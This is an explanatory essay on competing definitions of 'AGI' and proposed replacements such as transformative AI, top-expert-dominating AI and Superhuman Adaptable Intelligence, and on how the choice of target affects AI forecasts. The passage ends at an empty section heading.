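# Alternatives to "AGI" as the target of AI capability, and their effect on forecasts

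## What "AGI" has meant and what a forecast target must specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does only one kind of task, however well. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal, and forecasters have long tried to estimate when it will arrive. Some of them use the term for a machine about as capable as an educated adult, others for a machine that could have done Einstein's work, and others for a change in the economy.

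A forecast target is the event or level whose date or probability a forecast gives. Two people who give different years for "AGI" may disagree about how fast AI will improve, or they may have different targets in mind. Partly for this reason, researchers, companies and governments have proposed replacements for the term. One is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. To judge whether a replacement would be better, it helps to know what "AGI" has meant and what any forecast target must specify.

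### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper Mark Gubrud wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off a new arms race among the major powers. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can take over wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind, such as in managing a mine, flying an airplane, or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace one.

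The phrase did not spread from there. *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes how it came up again in the early 2000s, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was preparing a book with the working title "Real AI". He thought that title was too controversial, so he asked friends by email for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the other suggestions less, so he used it for the book and began to use it more widely. Someone pointed him to Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

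Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains why the term "AGI" caught on in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. After the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, some researchers felt that their colleagues were training machines for single tasks and had lost sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down that divided the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else, although much of the "narrow" work later turned out to help. In both accounts, AGI began as the name of a research program, which did not need a definition of what would count as achieving it, and nobody provided one.

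### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the company has since varied its wording. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy or work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's new statement of principles shifted the focus from a future AGI to present questions.

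Legg took a different route with Marcus Hutter, and left humans out altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and chooses actions in reply. The environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else that a computer could in principle simulate. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum over all such environments:

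Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length of the shortest program that describes it, and the formula gives simpler environments more weight. According to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Legg and Hutter offer this as a basis for any test of AGI. A forecaster cannot use it as it stands, because the formula sets no score at which an agent becomes "general", and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as purely theoretical and unsuited to evaluating real agents directly.

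Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has the most demanding definition of the four. In an interview with Big Technology he defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and stressed that he meant all of them. Solving a known equation or conjecture would not be enough for him. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he wants AGI to propose groundbreaking conjectures, as a new Einstein would, or to match a Picasso or a Mozart in the arts, and that he expects it in five to ten years. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that his definition had never changed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

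*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. It takes ten areas of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of test results, and adapts the tests for machines to produce a percentage score. The paper states that this definition describes human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that the score does not directly predict automation.

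A system could easily meet one of these definitions and miss another. An AI with every ability of a well-educated adult and nothing more would be AGI to Hendrycks and colleagues but not to Hassabis. It might well fall short of the definition in OpenAI's charter too, because much valuable work depends on specialist know-how that Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out. An AI that did most paid work but could not store new memories would be AGI under the charter but score below 100% on the Hendrycks tests.

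### What a target has to fix

Anyone forecasting AGI, or a replacement for it, has to specify which tasks count, which humans the machine must match, whether it may learn the tasks first, whether physical work is included, what the machine may cost, and who decides whether it has met the target. One-sentence definitions rarely specify all of these.

| Choice | OpenAI's charter | Legg and Hutter | Hassabis | Hendrycks and colleagues |
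|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Most economically valuable work | All computable environments | All human cognitive capabilities | Ten areas of cognition |
| Which humans | Not specified | None | Up to an Einstein or a Mozart | A well-educated adult |
| Do or learn | Not specified | Faster learning counts for more | Not specified | Storing new information is one of the ten areas |
| Physical work | Not specified | Not excluded | Cognitive only | Excluded |
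| Cost | Not specified | Ignored | Not specified | Not measured |
| Who judges | Not specified | A formula, not directly usable on real systems | Not specified | Anyone, by hand |

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the phrase "most economically valuable work" leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. For example, an AI might be able to do nine tenths of the tasks in every office job but never the last tenth, which is remembering what a client wanted last month. It could then do most office work if we count tasks, but none if we count only jobs it can do in full.

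Breadth is also separate from skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely put a sentence together. He concludes that AGI arrived with the language models, which would mean that any forecast of a target requiring only breadth is already out of date.

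The choice of comparison group can change a target just as much. Most adults cannot read a chest X-ray, so a system that beats the average adult at it may still be worse than every working radiologist. Hendrycks and colleagues count only what well-educated individuals can commonly do, which excludes their combined knowledge. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) sets a much higher bar, since it must be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind grade systems by level instead of choosing one group, but Scientific American notes that their paper offers no way to establish the human benchmarks. Legg and Hutter dropped the comparison. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and they thought ranking machines this way would work badly because machines keep changing and some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude.

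Whether a machine must be able to do a task now or only be able to learn it is an old problem in the study of intelligence. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns faster but currently makes more mistakes. They show the same trade-off with two artificial agents. One quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round. The other explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36, but the second agent catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that. Which agent is better therefore depends on how many rounds are counted. Similarly, the assessment of an AI that would be useless on its first day in a new job and excellent after a month depends on when it is tested. Legg and Hutter favor learning as quickly as the problem allows. Joscha Bach, another early AGI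 researcher, applies a similar standard to present systems, telling Musser that a truly intelligent machine should not have to take in the entire internet first.

People once assumed that human-level AI would be able to do physical work. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. The "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs while computers improved rapidly at mathematics, and Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions then lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A World Economic Forum council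 on AGI now works with a definition limited to "digital settings", which an AI could meet while failing the coffee test.

A forecast target must also specify cost, which is easier to overlook. If an AI drafts contracts as well as a good lawyer, but the computing for each one costs $20,000 and the lawyer charges $2,000, the capability exists but almost nobody will use it. Gubrud was already comparing computers with brains "on a per-cost basis". The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers include cost in their target, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues set no such limit for TED-AI, which they describe as able to automate almost all remote cognitive work "given adequate resources".

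Someone must also judge whether AGI has arrived. Musser reports that when OpenAI released its model Astra on September 3, 2026, the company said AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Further tests of Astra would not settle this disagreement unless the two sides first agreed on what to test. The judge may also have a stake in the verdict. Hassabis, whose company competes with OpenAI, told Big Technology that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid the problem by specifying tasks that anyone can check by hand.

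### Capability, deployment and effects on society

A target can settle all of this and still leave open what has to happen in the world before it counts as reached. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. In the first, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, deployment, the capability is part of widely used products or ways of working. In the third, AI measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale. Language models drafted most of the RAND review under researchers' direction and checking, so its figures are best checked against the original studies. The three stages don't depend on those figures because they are a conceptual distinction.

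The gaps between stages can be long. When American factories switched to electricity, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

They use the stages to reconcile two seemingly contradictory forecasts, a computer scientist's "AGI by 2030" and an economist's "no major labor impact until 2045". Suppose that in 2030 a company has an internal system that can do most office work, but legal and security concerns keep the company from releasing it for three years. Other firms then spend a decade reorganizing their work around it, and wages and employment do not shift noticeably until 2045. Both forecasts would then be correct, and the 15-year gap would be shorter than the one for electricity.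 But this reconciliation works only for someone who accepts a lag of that length. Anyone who expects AI to spread through the economy in two or three years has to reject one of the forecasts, and the disagreement is then about the speed of adoption.

The right stage to forecast depends on who will use the forecast. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used. They would base labor and education policy on the observed economic effects.

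### Median years and resolution criteria

Forecasts of AGI usually reach the public as a single year. That year is usually the median, the year by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that AGI has been reached. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI at 20% by 2030, 50% by 2038 and 80% by 2060. Her median year is 2038, but she thinks AGI is just as likely to come later or never as to come by then. A colleague who says 5% by 2030, 50% by 2038 and 95% by 2046 has the same median year but thinks AGI by 2030 is only a quarter as likely as she does. Someone who thinks AGI will probably never arrive has no median year.

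To find out who was right, they need resolution criteria, the written rule that decides whether the target has been reached. Suppose a forecasting website asks whether, by the end of 2038, an AI system working through an ordinary computer will complete at least 90 of 100 tasks from ten named professions, for no more than the professionals charge, in the judgment of three named examiners. This wording specifies the tasks, the humans used for comparison, whether physical work counts, the cost limit and the judges. It also requires the system to complete the tasks, so one that could learn them but hasn't yet does not count. Our forecaster may now answer 65% and give a median year of 2034, because this target is easier than what she meant by AGI, not because she has changed her mind about AI. If the website then drops the cost condition, every system that would have passed before still passes,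 so her probability can only rise or stay the same.

Real forecasting platforms face the same task. Sarma and colleagues argue that the platforms' need for concrete, checkable rules narrows the target, so their dates are probably earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. This reasoning holds when a rule leaves out tasks that the broader definition includes. But a rule can also add a requirement, such as a robot that assembles a model car, which can only leave the date unchanged or make it later.

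## Why researchers want to replace the term, and why others keep it

Critics of the term "AGI" make four main arguments for dropping it. They say that no evidence could settle what counts as AGI, that AI's abilities are too uneven for AGI to arrive at one moment, that reaching AGI would not by itself change much, and that AGI is a poor goal for research. A forecaster can accept one of these arguments and reject another.

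### A dispute that evidence may not settle

The philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term "essentially contested concepts" for certain concepts from politics, art and morality. No test settles how to apply them the way an X-ray usually settles whether an arm is broken. Competent people keep disagreeing because the words express approval or disapproval as well as describing something. Two critics may agree about everything on a canvas, for example, and still disagree about whether it is art.

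Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that AGI shares several of their features. According to the paper, AGI definitions count different things, such as the tasks a system completes, the jobs it could take over, or how efficiently it learns. Choosing among these depends partly on what people value, which no test of an AI system can reveal. Aguilera Briones concludes that better evidence about AI's abilities will not by itself end the dispute over whether AGI has arrived.

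The paper does not offer another definition. It offers a procedure for judging definitions and the claims that people base on them. The user rates a definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether people can turn it into a test and agree on the result
- whether it requires breadth across fields that nobody can pick after seeing how a system performs
- whether it states if the system must set its own goals
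- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, such as which humans
- whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time

The user then records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, which outsiders can check it, and who may change the rule. The procedure gives no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements it is meant to expose.

Aguilera Briones applies it to five kinds of definition. One comes from François Chollet, creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

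| Definition | Testable | Breadth | Own goals | Comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

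The paper then considers a common claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The definition in the table's top row can support this claim if everyone accepts the choice of tasks. The definition in OpenAI's charter can't settle it without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly. On Google DeepMind's scale, the systems are at the lowest level, "Emerging". They fail the Hendrycks tests because of poor long-term memory, and they fail Chollet's because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the hidden puzzles. These results apply to systems from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better. The procedure also needs more testing, since Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the rating alone.

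The best reply is that forecasters don't need everyone to agree on what AGI means, as long as they say which definition they are using. The table contains two definitions that Aguilera Briones considers highly testable. A forecast of when an AI will score 100% on the Hendrycks tests can be right or wrong even if half of its readers would not call that AGI. The argument therefore counts only against forecasting "AGI" without defining it. The five criteria are also meant for public verdicts, such as those that trigger a law or a contract. Aguilera Briones accepts that forecasting would call for different priorities and favor definitions tied to measurable trends.

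### Do critics of the Nature comment dispute the facts or the word?

A debate from early 2026 offers a way to test this argument. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in Nature, answered yes. If Aguilera Briones is right, we should expect many of its critics to accept what the systems can do but still refuse to call it general intelligence.

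Chen and colleagues informally define AGI as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary and propose judging machines as we judge other people, by conversation and problem-solving rather than by looking inside their heads. A University of California article by Erika Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models already meet the lower two tiers, and they don't require the superhuman tier because few humans would reach it.

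Many of the replies are about the concept of general intelligence. Chen and colleagues grant that language models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, but they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while speaking only when asked a question. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations. Both sides accept that the models lack this ability but disagree about whether general intelligence requires it. Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that it is inconsistent for Chen and colleagues to refer to what humans can do in their definition while treating the demand for a body as bias in favor of humans.

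Tim Maudlin goes further and denies that behavior could ever be enough to establish intelligence. In principle, he writes, a gigantic table listing a suitable reply to every possible input could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He thinks it reasonable to infer intelligence from a person's behavior, but not from the same behavior in a machine that engineers built to produce it. Vannacci (2026) argues similarly in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature. Language models work by predicting tokens (small pieces of text), and Vannacci thinks this explains their behavior without assuming intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require behavior that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. It is hard to see how any machine could meet that standard, since whatever a machine does results from its mechanism.

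Other critics object to the question itself. *Turing cycles* (2026) faults the comment for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. Chen and colleagues also assume that humans have general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions that assumption.

But some of the disagreement is about facts. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the comment redefines AGI, and that current systems are unreliable, sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and poor at transferring skills to new fields. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment,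 while the models tended to answer confidently. Researchers can repeat such experiments with each new model, and better results would weaken this part of their argument.

The debate therefore only partly supports Aguilera Briones. No improvement in test scores would persuade Maudlin, who objects to the inference from behavior. Higher scores could persuade someone whose main worry is reliability. That person could accept Chen and colleagues' definition and think only that they announced AGI too early.

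### Uneven abilities and the single date

Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, raises a different problem in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Researchers call AI's abilities "jagged" when a system does well at one task and badly at another that people find about as hard. A year before the talk, leading models answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

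Later models may handle the lines easily, but Toner expects new gaps to appear because some of the causes may last. AI companies can train a model intensively on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check a business strategy that takes years to play out. A user can paste a codebase into a model, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to call for an exception. Some jobs also expose the model to people who are trying to trick it. Others depend on physical experience even when they look like office work. An event planner can do a lot online but will probably do the job worse without walking through the venue.

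If these differences persist, AI will reach human level at different tasks years apart, and there will be no single moment when AGI arrives. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reach a similar view from philosophy. They reject the idea that AI is progressing along a single scale of intelligence and expect it to combine superhuman abilities in some fields with subhuman ones in others.

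A defender of the term "AGI" can reply that uneven progress still allows a definite date. Suppose AI matches people at programming in 2027, at accounting in 2030 and at running a laboratory in 2041. If AGI requires all three, it arrives in 2041, and if it requires most of them, it arrives in 2030. But neither date shows when each ability arrived, and by 2041 programmers would have been living with the change for 14 years. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, so they disagree about how capable it is and how fast it is improving. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a date for each ability as well as one for the whole set.

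The gaps might also close quickly. Some people expect AI that can do AI research to fix its own remaining weaknesses. In the example, accounting and laboratory work might then follow programming within months, and one date would describe all three well enough. Toner says they may be right, and that AI could remain uneven for a long time and still eventually surpass humans at everything. The disagreement is about how long the gaps will last, which can itself be forecast. She prefers to ask how crazy things will get and how soon.

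### AGI as a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a clearly defined AGI would matter less than people think. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and it changed the world at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think people could miss the arrival of AGI, and that it would not change the world immediately.

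Researchers who want to replace the term "AGI" doubt that anyone could observe it, because each way of defining it has a problem. Under OpenAI's charter, for example, whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people, which a laboratory test can't measure. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which is hard to detect in a machine. Most definitions rely on tests, which encourage companies to build systems that pass them without being useful elsewhere.

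Narayanan and Kapoor also expect decades to pass between the capability and its economic effects, as with electricity, because companies have to develop products and train workers, and laws have to change. They note that annual growth averaged below 3% even during the Industrial Revolution, which was remarkable for how long growth continued.

On catastrophic risk, they distinguish a system's capability, meaning the tasks it can solve, from its power, meaning what people allow it to do. A system can prove a theorem with capability alone, but it also needs permission to order laboratory materials. If people control the permissions, no level of capability automatically puts AI beyond human control. They conclude that businesses and governments have no reason to change their plans when a company announces AGI.

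The strongest reply is that if an AI system could design a better successor, which then designed a better one still, capabilities might rise much faster than companies and governments could adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, because AI research also depends on limited computing power and real-world data. But they accept that they could be wrong and call for early warning systems. They add that AGI definitions do not capture self-improvement, since a system could meet such a definition without being able to improve itself, or the reverse. This is a reason to forecast automated AI research separately, but in making the point they also concede that some capability milestones could matter a great deal.

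Slow adoption is also less reassuring about harm because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, harm can occur before systems are widely used. The distinction between capability and power helps here only if developers and users restrict what their systems can do. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that business incentives and regulation will ensure that they do.

Declaring AGI has also carried contractual consequences. Aguilera Briones describes terms, announced by OpenAI and Microsoft in October 2025, under which Microsoft would keep certain exclusive rights until OpenAI declared AGI and an independent panel of experts verified the claim. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. The earlier terms gave the AGI threshold practical importance, but they aren't evidence that AI itself changes on reaching it.

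In the Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht says that newer models are useful for summarizing data and writing code, and that he doesn't think it matters whether they are generally intelligent. The article suggests that cost per task may matter far more. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per puzzle in an efficient setting and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. A company deciding whether to use such a model would learn more from those prices than from knowing whether it counts as AGI.

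### AGI as a goal for research

A target can also influence what people build. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should stop treating AGI as its overarching goal. They hold that researchers should choose goals for their scientific, engineering or social merit and state them specifically enough to tell success from failure, and they argue that AGI makes both harder.

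According to the paper, a shared word makes researchers think they agree on a goal when they do not. Vague goals also make weak experiments easier to defend, because researchers can decide afterwards what a result supports. For example, they might treat a model's ability to link specific objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", although nobody has shown that it corresponds to the human ability. Definitions can also hide value judgments behind technical language, and the paper gives Legg and Hutter's formula as an example.

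Money and luck can also influence which goals researchers pursue. For decades, researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's language models, for reasons that turned out to be misguided. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that commercial incentives and competition for top test scores now narrow the field in a similar way. They also warn of "generality debt", in which a team that promises a general system puts off deciding what the system is for, much as programmers take shortcuts that take more work to fix later. The word "general" is itself unclear, and their paper lists eight meanings in machine learning, including doing many known tasks, handling unfamiliar data and accepting many kinds of input.

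They propose pursuing many specific goals instead, and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing them. The Science article *The next Turing tests* has a similar aim. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test*, it proposes asking whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, instead of ranking all systems by how close they are to human level.

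A vague goal can be useful when a field has become too cautious. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, a person who talked about building thinking machines was regarded as "a nutcase", and the term gave him and other early AGI researchers a common cause. Several of the problems above also exist without AGI. Researchers chase test scores in narrow fields too, and the neglect of deep learning shows that a field can choose badly without AGI as its goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that their concerns extend beyond AGI and claim only that it makes the problems worse. They give examples but do not measure how much worse. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI.

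The argument that AGI is a bad goal has less force for forecasting, because it can be useful to forecast outcomes nobody wants, as epidemiologists do with pandemics. If companies are spending heavily to build AGI, people have reason to ask when they might succeed, whether or not the companies should be trying.

### The case for keeping the word

One reason to keep the term "AGI" is that it lets people compare forecasts over time. Suppose a survey asks researchers in 2022 when AGI will arrive, and the median answer is 2060. In 2026 it asks about a new target instead, and the median answer is 2040. Readers couldn't tell how much of the 20-year difference came from changed beliefs about AI and how much came from the new target.

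However, that benefit depends on keeping the same definition, which keeping the word does not guarantee. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious. Forecasts of "AGI" from different years may therefore have different targets. The survey could adopt a new name and still allow comparison by asking the old question alongside the new one for a few years.

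"AGI" is also a familiar term. A journalist can use it and expect many readers to think of a machine about as capable as a person, whereas "top-expert-dominating AI" needs an explanation first. Aguilera Briones notes that people who only need a shared vocabulary can tolerate more vagueness than a court or a regulator can. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that familiarity also makes it easy for people to misunderstand each other. Toner recommends asking people who are skeptical of AGI, "what if AI just keeps getting better?" She finds this leads to a better conversation.

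The most serious objection to replacing the term "AGI" is that the replacements may become just as vague. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that "human-level AI", "strong AI" and "superintelligence" attract the same kinds of disagreement. Toner acknowledges that people can also measure "crazy" in different ways. If a carefully defined new term becomes popular, many people will use it without reading the definition, and companies will have reasons to claim they have reached it. Clear resolution criteria protect a forecast from this, and forecasters can attach them to AGI as easily as to a new term. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the old name, and Aguilera Briones still gave their definition the highest rating for testability.

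## Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence and other targets based on learning

Some researchers would replace AGI with a target based on what a system can learn rather than what it can already do. The best-known proposal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv proposed in February 2026. They define SAI as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do.

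Whether an AI counts as SAI depends on its ability to learn, so one that cannot read a chest X-ray today could still qualify if it could learn to do so better than any radiologist. Already reading X-rays, drafting contracts and playing chess better than people would not be enough if the AI could learn nothing else.

### What the SAI paper argues

Goldfeder and colleagues take five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful sense.
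2. AI can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Researchers and companies do not agree on what "AGI" means.
4. The existing definitions are inadequate.
5. The field should aim for SAI, which favors two technical approaches, self-supervised learning and world models.

Their case for the first position starts with evolution. Humans are good at walking, seeing and handling objects because their ancestors needed these skills to survive. People find chess hard, although a computer needs little computing power to play it better than any of them. Goldfeder and colleagues think that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards. In their view, people believe they are general because they don't notice all the things they can't do.

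The paper sorts definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether the AI must be able to do tasks immediately or only be able to learn them. The second is whether the tasks that count are anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Legg and Hutter's formula covers anything at all, while OpenAI's charter covers only important things that humans can do. SAI requires the ability to learn important tasks, including ones that humans can't do.

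Goldfeder and colleagues then apply three tests. A definition must be feasible, meaning that such a system could exist in theory. It must be consistent, meaning that anything it calls "general" really is general. It must also be assessable, so that researchers can measure their progress. Each of the seven entries in the paper's table fails at least one test.

| Definition | Failed test | Reason given |
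|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| OpenAI's wording, credited to Google DeepMind researchers | Consistent | It covers only work of economic value |
| Hassabis | Consistent | It covers only humans and only cognitive tasks |
| Chollet | Consistent | He calls human cognition general only "in a limited sense" |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Feasible | Doing so many tasks well would take unlimited resources |
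| Legg and Hutter | Feasible | The same, for all computable environments |
| OpenAI's charter | Assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

The table lists the wording from OpenAI's charter twice, under different authors and with different faults. These faults are compatible, since according to a note, some definitions have several faults and the table gives only one for each. But both entries are OpenAI's definition, so the table covers six distinct definitions.

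Four of the seven verdicts are objections to the word "general". If Hendrycks and colleagues renamed their target "educated-adult AI", this objection would disappear and the expected date would stay the same. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a word's meaning matters when it names a whole field's goal, since researchers who think humans are general may settle for imitating them. That is a reason to choose research goals carefully, but it doesn't make the target harder to forecast.

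The verdict on Google DeepMind's levels is harder to accept. Human workers together do all human tasks with limited resources. An AI that could learn any of those tasks could learn them one after another, or many copies of it could each learn a different one. If SAI is feasible, a system that can do most of what humans do is probably feasible too.

The fifth position, on how to build SAI, involves self-supervised learning and world models. Self-supervised learning means learning from data without human labels, for example by predicting the hidden part of a picture. A world model lets a system predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize language models that produce text one token at a time because their errors accumulate. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens will be free of errors about 37% of the time,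 and an answer of 1,000 tokens almost never. This calculation assumes that the system doesn't correct its mistakes. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that SAI does not require any specific architecture, so a forecaster can use the target without sharing their technical views.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem shows

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that true generality is not feasible. They rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

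For example, if a lamp is either on or off on each of four nights, there are 16 possible sequences. A program predicts the fourth night from the first three. Each of the eight possible beginnings has two endings, one with the lamp on and one with it off, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Every program therefore gets exactly 8 of the 16 sequences right, whether it predicts that the lamp will stay the same, that it will change, or anything else.

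This is true only if all 16 sequences count equally. If the owner of the lamp is away for the week, the lamp will probably stay the same, and a program that predicts no change will do better than the others. The real world has many such patterns. For example, objects usually stay where people leave them, and the laws of physics are the same everywhere. One learning method could use these patterns to do well at every task people care about, and its failures on the countless patternless problems that nobody will ever face would not matter.

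The theorem therefore shows that no method is best at everything, but one machine might still be able to learn all the tasks in the human world. It also doesn't count directly against Legg and Hutter's formula, because the formula gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. SAI avoids the theorem by leaving out useless tasks, and definitions that include only human tasks avoid it too. Replacing doing with learning would not be enough, because the theorem applies to learning methods.

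Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. But people care about a finite number of tasks, and those tasks don't each need a separate share. For example, knowing Spanish makes Italian easier to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, but point out that it can also hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity in a model. How often each happens is an empirical question.

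The evidence so far is mixed. In favor of specialization, the paper cites AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein structure because its developers designed it for that one problem. The paper concludes that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. Against specialization, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits one general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics and beating a Pokémon game. This is the company's own account, and a specialist might have done either task more cheaply, but it shows that a single model can do well in very different fields.

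The claim that specialization wins is also hard to test because the paper counts specialization within a single model. Some large models send different queries to different parts of the network, and Goldfeder and colleagues treat their success as further evidence for specialists, even though such a model is a generalist to its user. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose training separate small models to superhuman level in single fields, such as law or biochemistry, and having another model divide each question among them. They expect such a collection to approach the breadth of AGI as it grows. Whether it would also be SAI depends on how quickly it could add a specialist for a new field. Anyone writing a forecasting question would have to specify whether a collection of models counts as one system.

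### The dispute over whether humans are general

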